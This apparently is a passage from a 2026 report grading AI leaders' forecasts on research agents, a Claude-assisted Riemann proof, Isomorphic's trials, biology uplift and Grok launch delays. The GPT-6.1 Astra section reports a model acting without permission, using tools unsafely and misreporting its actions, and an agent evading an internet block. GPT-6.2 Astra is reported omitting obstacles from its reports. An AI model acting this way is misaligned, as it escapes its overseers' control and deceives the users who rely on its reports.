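A test by outside researchers that summer shows more clearly what the agents lacked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model for tables of data could detect new data unlike what it was built to handle. The researchers who had written the papers worded the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The findings were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised them or looked them up.

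Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credit for experiments, and full access to the web. The agents handled all the engineering, apart from one fault in the surrounding software that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

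The agents started with hypotheses close to the authors' own first ideas, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal exists, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of rethinking the research. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model.

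Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had spent months on the same questions. To check whether the model or its software caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models were older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already training in August, so a stronger system might have done better.

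Getting a paper through a conference's anonymous review is weaker evidence of research ability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

Reviewers are inconsistent enough to make this a real concern. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. (Sakana AI was open about its attempts. It entered three AI-written manuscripts in a workshop's review, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance.)

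The two rejected papers are consistent with OpenAI's claim about an intern, because an intern is given a well-defined task. The agents failed at the parts a supervisor would normally handle, such as deciding what evidence would answer the question and when to start again. OpenAI's second goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, requires that judgement and is still unresolved.

### Discoveries in mathematics

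In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". That November, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI has since produced a much larger claimed result for mathematicians to check.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum:

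ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing.

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel checks each step using fixed rules of logic, so readers need to trust the kernel but not Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

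A valid Lean proof can mislead people if it proves something other than what its author claims. For example, someone could define "zero of the function" so narrowly that the function has no zeros, which would make the theorem true but worthless. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file, and several separately written checkers accepted it.

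The certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims to have proved, and it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medallist James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge hasn't published a readable version. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he said that the widely reported length of 250,000 pages was a joke and that the Lean code was "full of garbage". He thinks the argument could become much simpler.

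The Clay Mathematics Institute pays $1 million for a proof only after it has been published, scrutinized for at least two years and generally accepted by mathematicians. The institute therefore could not award the prize before the end of 2028, and it has not decided whether a proof that relies heavily on AI qualifies. The two forecasts were about discoveries, so whether the prize is awarded matters little for them.

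How much of the work Claude did matters more. Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. A strict reader of Altman's forecast could object that a system that needs an expert to steer it has not figured out the insight by itself. Nobody can judge how original the main ideas are until somebody understands them. OpenAI's forecast is easier to judge because it required only that AI be capable of very small discoveries, and a proof of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics surely meets that standard.

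The evidence for OpenAI's largest result is weaker. In September the company claimed to have solved another of the Clay Institute's problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Two months later the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Mathematicians also dispute who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI reached its answer by the same route. Critics say that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI strongly denies this. If the critics are right, people supplied the proof's central idea,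 so even a correct proof would be poor evidence for Altman's forecast.

The Riemann proof fulfils OpenAI's forecast, and Altman's too if expert guidance is allowed. Both had a deadline of 31 December 2026, so their slip ratios are at most about 0.9. The true ratios are probably lower, because smaller discoveries came first. In August, for instance, Anthropic announced that a Claude model it had not released had strengthened an old result connected with the hypothesis. Altman's "likely" counts as 75 percent, which gives him a Brier score of 0.06. OpenAI gets the same score if "expect" means about the same as "likely".

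OpenAI was too cautious about larger discoveries. If the Riemann proof counts as a "more significant" one, it came about a year after the company made its forecast, roughly halfway to January 2028. Anthropic was also cautious, saying when it announced the August result that it did not expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to ETV Bharat. The proof may rely on other methods, so this isn't strictly a failed prediction. But both companies seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics, whereas most errors in this record overestimated progress.

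It probably helped that mathematics is easy to verify, as Hassabis mentioned at Davos. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could learn that a study was going wrong only from reviewers' opinions, and they used those opinions badly. In medicine, finding out whether an idea works can take years.

### The first Isomorphic drug in a clinical trial

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and he runs it alongside his work at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he said that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. On 20 January 2026 he said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported.

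The deadline moved by 12 months. Since Hassabis gave the first date in 2025, at most 12.6 months passed between his two statements, so the slip rate is:

slip rate ≥ 12 ÷ 12.6 ≈ 0.95

If he first gave the date in July 2025, the rate would be about 1.8. But the rate is based on a single revision, and it will mean little if the first trial begins on the new date.

By late November, Isomorphic Labs had not begun a trial. When the company announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion, pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) noted that the company had yet to move any drug candidate into trials. In its own announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote that its laboratory results were "setting the stage for clinical entry", but it did not say which candidate would come first or when people would receive it, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn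 for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) pointed out. A company that expected to start a trial within six weeks would have had good reason to tell investors, although it might also have kept quiet to avoid announcing another date it could miss.

The Pharma Letter's company profile, *Isomorphic Labs*, still gives the end of 2026 as the date for both the company's first application to test a drug in people and its first human trial. In the United States, a company normally must wait 30 days after applying before it starts testing, so an application filed in December would probably be too late for an American trial to start in 2026. Some other countries have faster procedures.

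The verdict on the first deadline is "not met". If no trial has begun by 4 December 2026, the slip ratio is at least 1.9, and it would be 2 or more even if the first patient received a drug on the last day of the year. The second deadline is still open.

These dates are partly promises, because Isomorphic decides which molecule to test and could meet a deadline by choosing a weaker one. It cannot fully control the laboratory and animal studies that regulators require before human trials. Several of its candidates are in those studies now, and designing molecules faster doesn't shorten the studies much.

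The delay is also weak evidence about computer-designed drugs from other companies. Schrödinger's software, which combines physics simulations with machine learning, helped produce a psoriasis pill that is awaiting a decision by the US regulator, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. The company's chief executive says people didn't hear about it because "we weren't calling it AI".

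Isomorphic's models have improved on tests. The company reports that its newest system accurately predicts the position of a small molecule in about half of the hardest cases, twice the rate of AlphaFold 3, an earlier model it built with DeepMind. Nobody has independently replicated those results. Even if they hold up, fitting a molecule to its target is usually not the main difficulty. Hindustan Times explains that most drugs that fail in trials bind to their target well enough, but the target is the wrong one. Daphne Koller, who founded the drug developer Insitro, compares this to making a good key for the wrong lock.

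Drug company executives expect smaller gains than AI company leaders do. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, said AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight within a decade. He also hopes that 12 percent of the drugs that enter human trials will win approval, up from 8 percent. Even then, 88 of every 100 drugs would fail, so a first Isomorphic trial would settle Hassabis's prediction without showing that the drug works.

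### A warning about biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk of AI giving serious help to people planning biological attacks within two to three years. Under this report's usual rule for ranges, the deadline was July 2026, with July 2025 as a stricter test. His warning was about what AI systems would be able to do, so the absence of an attack cannot prove it wrong.

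Anthropic came close to confirming Amodei's warning in its own assessment just before the earlier date. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. It called the step a precaution and did not conclude that the model had reached that level, so the decision is evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously but does not confirm the warning.

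A randomised trial gives more direct evidence. Shen Zhou Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026; not the Hong who tested models on Epoch AI's work) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, about two years after Amodei spoke. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used is harmless and common in gene therapy research.

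The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only ordinary websites. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants received no instructions for the experiments, and the judges did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

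| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably miss a true doubling.

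The other results suggest some benefit. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. The model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, which would mean that AI raises the number of successes among 1,000 novices from about 66 to 87.

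The models' good scores on biology tests had suggested a larger effect. One reason for the difference is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In one task, the models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily recognise these mistakes. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

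The trial counts against the warning on the stricter date, at least for beginners working alone. It doesn't settle whether mid-2025 models could have seriously helped trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. It also doesn't cover models released in the following year, before the later deadline. The verdict for July 2026 is therefore "cannot be settled". Amodei gets no Brier score, because "substantial risk" could reasonably mean anything from 10 to 50 percent. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would be the most direct way to find out whether he was early or wrong.

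## Announced launch dates for models

Hassabis can influence when Isomorphic Labs starts its first drug trial, and AI company leaders have even more control over when their companies release a model. Predicted launch dates are therefore the weakest evidence of foresight among their claims, though they do show how well leaders can estimate the time their own projects will take. They are also the easiest claims to check, because a news report usually gives the release date.

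### Promised dates and actual ones

Most of the dated promises here come from Musk, who has named dates for at least five versions of Grok, the family of models made by his company xAI. He first scheduled Grok 2 for May 2024 and then moved it to August, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises world's most powerful AI by every metric by December* (2024). At the start of July he promised Grok 3 for the end of the year, according to Neowin's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 due in August* (2024). Grok 2 came out on 13 August, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, and Grok 3 followed on 17 February 2025, according to Shein's *Grok 3 Launches Today* (2025).

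| Promise | Made | Deadline | Launch | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Grok 2 in May | Spring 2024 | 31 May 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 74 days | At least 1.8 |
| Musk: Grok 2 in August | About 1 July 2024 | 31 August 2024 | 13 August 2024 | −18 days | 0.7 |
| Musk: Grok 3 by the end of the year | 1 July 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 days | 1.3 |
| Musk: Grok 3 within weeks | 13 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 17 February 2025 | −10 days | 0.3 |
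| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 | 2024 | 31 December 2024 | Dropped | None | None |
| Musk: Grok 5 by the end of the year | 7 August 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Not launched | At least 338 days | At least 3.3 |
| Musk: Grok 5 in the first quarter | Mid-November 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Not launched | At least 248 days | At least 2.8 |
| Musk: the model behind Grok 4.5 in two to three weeks | 25 May 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 24 days | 2.1 |
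| Musk: Grok 4.5 on 9 July | By 8 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 | 1 |

The Grok 5 figures assume that xAI has not released the model by 4 December 2026. The ratio for the first Grok 2 promise assumes that Musk gave the May date no earlier than 1 March; if he gave it later, the ratio would be higher. In the promise reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025), "weeks" is taken to mean two, the shortest reading.

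This report dates a launch from the day ordinary customers could use the model, and other definitions would change some verdicts. Grok 2's August date refers to a test version on Musk's social network, X. The list of versions gives 14 December for a version that developers could build into their own software, and using that date raises the slip ratio from 0.7 to 2.7. Staged launches also make the date depend on which customers count, as with the phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI began on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

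Musk missed the first date in the table for each of the four Grok models. The median slip ratio for those dates is about 2, so a typical model took roughly twice as long as he said. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, and the median would change if he gave earlier dates for any of them that the table doesn't include.

Musk's later dates look much better, except for Grok 5. He said on 13 February 2025 that Grok 3 would be released within weeks, and it came out four days later. His first estimate for Grok 4.5 was two to three weeks, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), a May post on a shop's blog. The model was still in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla on 28 June, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported on 8 July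 that Musk had set the launch for the next day, and Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) confirmed that xAI kept to that date.

Correctly predicting a launch date when the model is already finished is little evidence of forecasting skill. If these predictions counted as much as earlier ones, a leader could raise his success rate by announcing each launch again the day before, so it is fairer to judge him on the first date he gave publicly.

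### How far Grok 5 has slipped

On 7 August 2025 Musk wrote that Grok 5 "will be out before the end of this year". The promise has no hedge, so it counts as a 95 percent claim, and its failure gives him a Brier score of 0.90. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) recounts that in November he moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. That quarter also passed without a launch, and in June Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish news item, noted that no outsider knew when the model would appear. By August the target was the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models.

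The latest date is less clear. On 10 November 2026 Musk said that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", an Anthropic model, within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). If he meant the launch, the far end of that range is 10 February 2027. The deadline has then moved 406 days in the 460 days between his first statement and his latest:

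slip rate = 406 ÷ 460 ≈ 0.88

Each month, the announced launch came only about three and a half days closer. If xAI meets the February date, the slip ratio will be 3.8. If the date keeps slipping at the same rate, the ratio will be 8.5 and Grok 5 will launch around the start of 2029. This second figure is an extrapolation from one product, not a forecast, since a launch would end the series. But Musk may have been talking about how good the model would be in training, in which case the launch would be later still and the slip rate higher.

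xAI kept releasing other models while Grok 5 slipped, though more slowly than Musk planned. In June 2026 he said that it would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November, so at most three numbered models (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7) can have come out in the four months from July to October.

### Why models came late

The most common cause of delay in these cases is that the model was not good enough. Musk blamed part of Grok 2's delay on removing other models' output from its training data. Grok 4.7 was due on 12 September 2026, but Musk then said it needed a few more days. *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the likely reason. During reinforcement learning, xAI had penalised long answers too heavily, and the model learned to give up early on difficult tasks and to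 check its work carelessly.

Meta had a similar problem with Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models. Meta had already delayed the launch to June 2025 when the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay, to "fall or later", because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. But *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) points out that Meta never publicly committed to a date. Behemoth is therefore evidence of a late project but not of a failed public prediction, so it doesn't belong in the table.

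Computing capacity probably explains part of the delay to Grok 5. According to CometAPI, a SpaceX filing ties the model to Colossus 2, xAI's newest data centre. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis did not expect the site to be training large models at full scale until early 2026, and then only if xAI raised the money for the chips (*xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*). If Grok 5 needed the whole site, Musk's promise of a 2025 launch was never realistic. This explanation gets weaker with each month of delay after early 2026, although xAI was still planning to expand the site.

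Engineering and quality problems can also delay the same model. Musk said that his engineers had rewritten the software for training Grok 4.8 by reinforcement learning and for running it, "which took some extra time", according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. They also had to clean up the data that teaches the model to follow instructions. Nobody outside xAI can say how many weeks each task added.

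Finally, a company may hold back a capable model because of what the model might do, sometimes at a government's request. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after US officials requested more testing on national security grounds, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut*. Three months later, OpenAI decided on its own to hold back a model.

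### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, says the launch had been days or weeks away and the model was better than its predecessors at writing and finishing demanding tasks without help.

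GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two points in OpenAI's internal tests. It sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and it was less honest about which actions it had taken. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Earlier that month, OpenAI had stopped a wide range of work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around a block on internet access on 20 September. But that agent ran on a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

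Such a delay counts against a forecast only if the leader predicted when a model would be released, rather than when it would have a given ability. Suppose that in January 2026 an executive had predicted "a model that can finish a week of programming by October", and that GPT-6.1 Astra could do it in September. The prediction would be right even though no customer ever used the model. If he had predicted that customers would have it by October, he would be wrong, however good the reasons for the delay. The distinction also applies to the 90 percent mark on SWE-bench Verified, which Claude Mythos Preview reached two months before any model on general sale did.

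One objection is that staying within limits is part of doing a job. An employer would not consider a bookkeeper capable of doing the accounts if she moved money without permission and then misreported it. On this view, GPT-6.1 Astra lacked an ability that real work requires, and its delay should count as a miss for forecasts about agents replacing employees. Jain's explanation supports this view, since OpenAI had made the model less "lazy" when it met obstacles and has to balance that persistence against the risk that the model oversteps its authority. Grok 4.7 had the opposite fault of giving up too soon. Both companies were looking for the same balance, though only OpenAI's delay became known as a safety decision.

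The objection is right for forecasts about jobs, which are about work that someone can actually hand over. It is weaker for forecasts about test scores or dangerous abilities, because a model that breaks into computers without permission has still shown that it can.

Leaders could also use safety as a flattering excuse for a model that is simply late. The explanation is believable here because OpenAI admitted specific faults, including deceptive behaviour, the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The decision also suited its public position, since Altman had joined calls for slower development that month. The claim that the model was more capable still comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot test it because the company never released the model.

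OpenAI launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers got a better Astra after a short delay, 17 to 47 days later than an October launch. The extra time did not remove every fault, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and misleading reports had been one of the two reasons for shelving 6.1. The quoted results compare it only with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be much better than 6.1 in this respect.

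### Whether the problem is mainly Musk's

Plans slipped at all four companies. *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025) notes that Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 and dropped it. The article treats Grok 3 as part of a growing list of flagship models that missed their promised dates. Grok 3 arrived seven weeks late on a six-month promise, an unremarkable delay for a large software project.

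Musk's record looks worse partly because he announces so many launch dates. Meta kept its schedule for Behemoth private, and the October date for GPT-6.1 Astra became widely known only when OpenAI abandoned it. A company that announces a model only on launch day has no public date to miss, so the table can't show whether xAI misses its internal deadlines more often than its rivals do.

Musk's public dates are unreliable when he gives them months ahead. Grok 5 is unusual even for him. He promised it in less than five months, then missed two deadlines, and the launch slipped by at least eleven months. No other launch in this group was delayed nearly as badly. Late launches seem common across the industry, but on this evidence only Musk habitually replaces one confident date with another.

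### What a launch shows about the model

A missed launch date can be a sign of higher standards, because a company chooses which model to release under a given name. xAI could have called its July 2026 model Grok 5, but Musk missed his deadline by keeping the name for a larger one. The July model has 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), while Grok 5 reportedly has six trillion. Anthropic also could have released a modest improvement as Claude 3.5 Opus in December 2024.

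Musk promised that by December 2024 xAI would have the world's most powerful AI "by every metric". Grok 3 launched after that date, and Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* described it as the best available model on some important benchmarks. That was a strong result for a young company, but the model would not have met Musk's promise even if it had launched on time.

A launch date also can't show whether users will find a model with excellent scores hard to use. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi collected reactions to the model, though not through a survey, and found that most were negative because it solved very hard problems but often misjudged what its users wanted.

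A model's promised ability can shrink as its launch date slips. In November 2025 Musk expected Grok 5 to be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure. In September 2026 he still said that it might surpass everything then available and suggested that it would reach AGI, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). By November he said only that it should beat Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic had released two models stronger than that the day before. If Grok 5 comes out in February 2027 and narrowly beats Opus 5.5, it will fulfil his latest prediction but not the one he made in 2025.

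## Predictions of human-level AI within a few years

Musk has moved his predicted dates for AI as a whole much as he has for Grok 5. Several other leaders have also predicted when machines will match or surpass people. Their deadlines are mostly clear, but there is no agreed test of whether a machine is smarter than a person, so whether some of the predictions came true depends on how their terms are defined.

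### Musk's date for superhuman AI

In April 2024 Musk guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted him at the time in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk argued that the computing power devoted to AI was growing tenfold at least every nine months. At that pace it would have grown about 200-fold by the end of 2025, but he did not say how much computing power a machine needs to be smarter than a person.

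| Date of statement | What Musk expected | Deadline | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | 2025 | Not met |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Not met |
| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Open |
| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AI that will "beat all fields" | End of 2028 | Open |

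The 2020 claim is included only for comparison, because Musk had left OpenAI's board by then and had not yet founded xAI. The 2024 claim counts, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades it "mostly false", adding that it is hard to judge because AI abilities are jagged, meaning far better than people's at some tasks and worse at others that look easier. On a narrow reading, such as answering exam questions across many subjects, the models of 2025 may already have beaten any single person. But the best agent of that year failed 96 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which a person had completed. Few people would call that smarter than any human, so the verdict is "not met", with a slip ratio of at least 1.5. Musk said "probably", which gives him a Brier score of 0.56.

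In 2025 he said superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". That prediction has four weeks left to come true. If it fails, its Brier score will be 0.90, because "for sure" is at least as confident as a plain "will".

In *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*, Raj (2026) reports that Musk made the August 2026 claim while discussing AI agents' growing skill at hacking with Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel. Rauch remarked that people were running out of things to say AI could not do. Musk replied that by the end of 2027 it would do anything digital "at a superhuman level", except work that involves "shaping atoms".

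Between April 2024 and the end of August 2026, the deadline moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027:

slip rate = 24 months ÷ 29 months ≈ 0.83

Musk's predicted date was 21 months away when he first gave it. After 29 months, it was still 16 months away, so it had slipped by about 0.83 months for each month that passed. If it kept slipping at that rate, the event would happen in 2034 and the final slip ratio would be about 5.8. The slip rate is close to the 0.88 for Grok 5, although Musk has far less control over what the whole industry achieves than over what his own company releases.

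The figure is approximate because the wording changed. "Anything digital" leaves out physical work, which makes the 2026 claim easier to meet than one about every human ability. But the claim is harder to meet in another way, because it requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task, and a machine could be smarter than any person overall and still be poor at some of them. If the newer claim is easier overall, Musk's date for the original event has moved more than 24 months and the true slip rate is higher than the figure; if it is harder, the true rate is lower. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats the two as the same prediction with a later date, as most readers would have.

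Three weeks later Musk gave a still later date, writing in reply to the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would beat all fields by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest". If 2028 is counted as the deadline, the slip rate since 2024 rises to 1.2, and the deadline is 27 months from when he wrote, further away than at the start of that period. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, nevertheless describes his timeline as shrinking. His predicted date did move earlier after 2017, when he expected AI to surpass people at everything between 2030 and 2040, but since 2024 it has only moved later.

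Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars against these predictions, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the first bet to ten million. Musk never replied, according to Marcus. A bet would have been useful because it would have required the two men to agree on a test. Marcus had already proposed ten sample tasks at the end of 2024, some that ordinary people could do and others that only exceptional people could. In September 2026 he said AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. But Marcus is a party to the dispute, and *2025 in AI predictions* suggested that AI could perhaps already pass the reading comprehension task.

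In 2024, Musk also said that AI smarter than all humans working together, with computers to help them, was "probably five years away", Gizmodo reported. That prediction remains open until 2029, and it will be even harder to agree on a test for it.

### Claims in everyday words

Other leaders have described future AI by how it would come across in conversation or what it could do for people. In August 2023 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model might soon seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He thought this "could happen in two or three years", unless companies or governments slowed development for safety reasons. His range ended in August 2026.

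Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked the question, told Amodei in February 2026 that the prediction had been right. If so, the slip ratio is at most about 0.8. Patel relied on his own impression, not a controlled test, but few users would have disputed his judgment by early 2026. The verdict is "met on time". Because Amodei said "could", the Brier score is 0.25 and he gets no credit for skill.

Patel added that he felt unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. In 2023, Amodei had warned him against expecting this, saying that the model he was describing might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. A model that beats the average person at every task might still add little to research, he said, because research depends on perhaps a thousand leading experts, and companies would need time to fit a chatbot into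 the way they work. Amodei was right on both points, and they make his prediction more modest than it sounds.

Patel also remembered a stricter claim than the one Amodei had made. He recalled Amodei saying that the model would be hard to tell apart from an educated person, rather than basically like one. An expert interrogator might quickly expose a model by asking about five obscure subjects, since no person knows them all. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had already passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. If that was true in June 2023, the stricter version of Amodei's prediction had nearly come true before he made it.

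Graders disagree more sharply about Altman's 2021 forecast. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) predicted that within five years, by mid-March 2026, "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice". Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Just Made Some Eye-Popping Predictions About GPT-5* said about a year before that deadline that the essay's predictions "held true". Boys Who Cried AI's *Sam Altman*, part of an online archive of missed predictions, marks the same sentence incorrect because no system does these things reliably, at a professional standard, without human oversight.

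Altman's sentence contains no such standard. By the end of 2023, anyone could paste a contract into ChatGPT or describe a symptom to it and get an answer, so on a literal reading the prediction came true early, with a slip ratio of at most 0.6. The archive's stricter reading has some basis, because the essay was about machines taking over paid work, and advice that a lawyer has to check is a different product from a lawyer's advice. On that reading, the prediction probably failed, with a ratio of at least 1.1, though the archive cites no test of legal or medical work. Altman's plain "will" counts as a 95 percent probability, so his Brier score is close to zero on the literal reading and 0.90 on the strict one.

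The archive also makes two mistakes that count against Altman. It gives 2025 as the due date, which is a year too early, and it cites the lack of AI on assembly lines and as companions, although he had allowed ten years for both.

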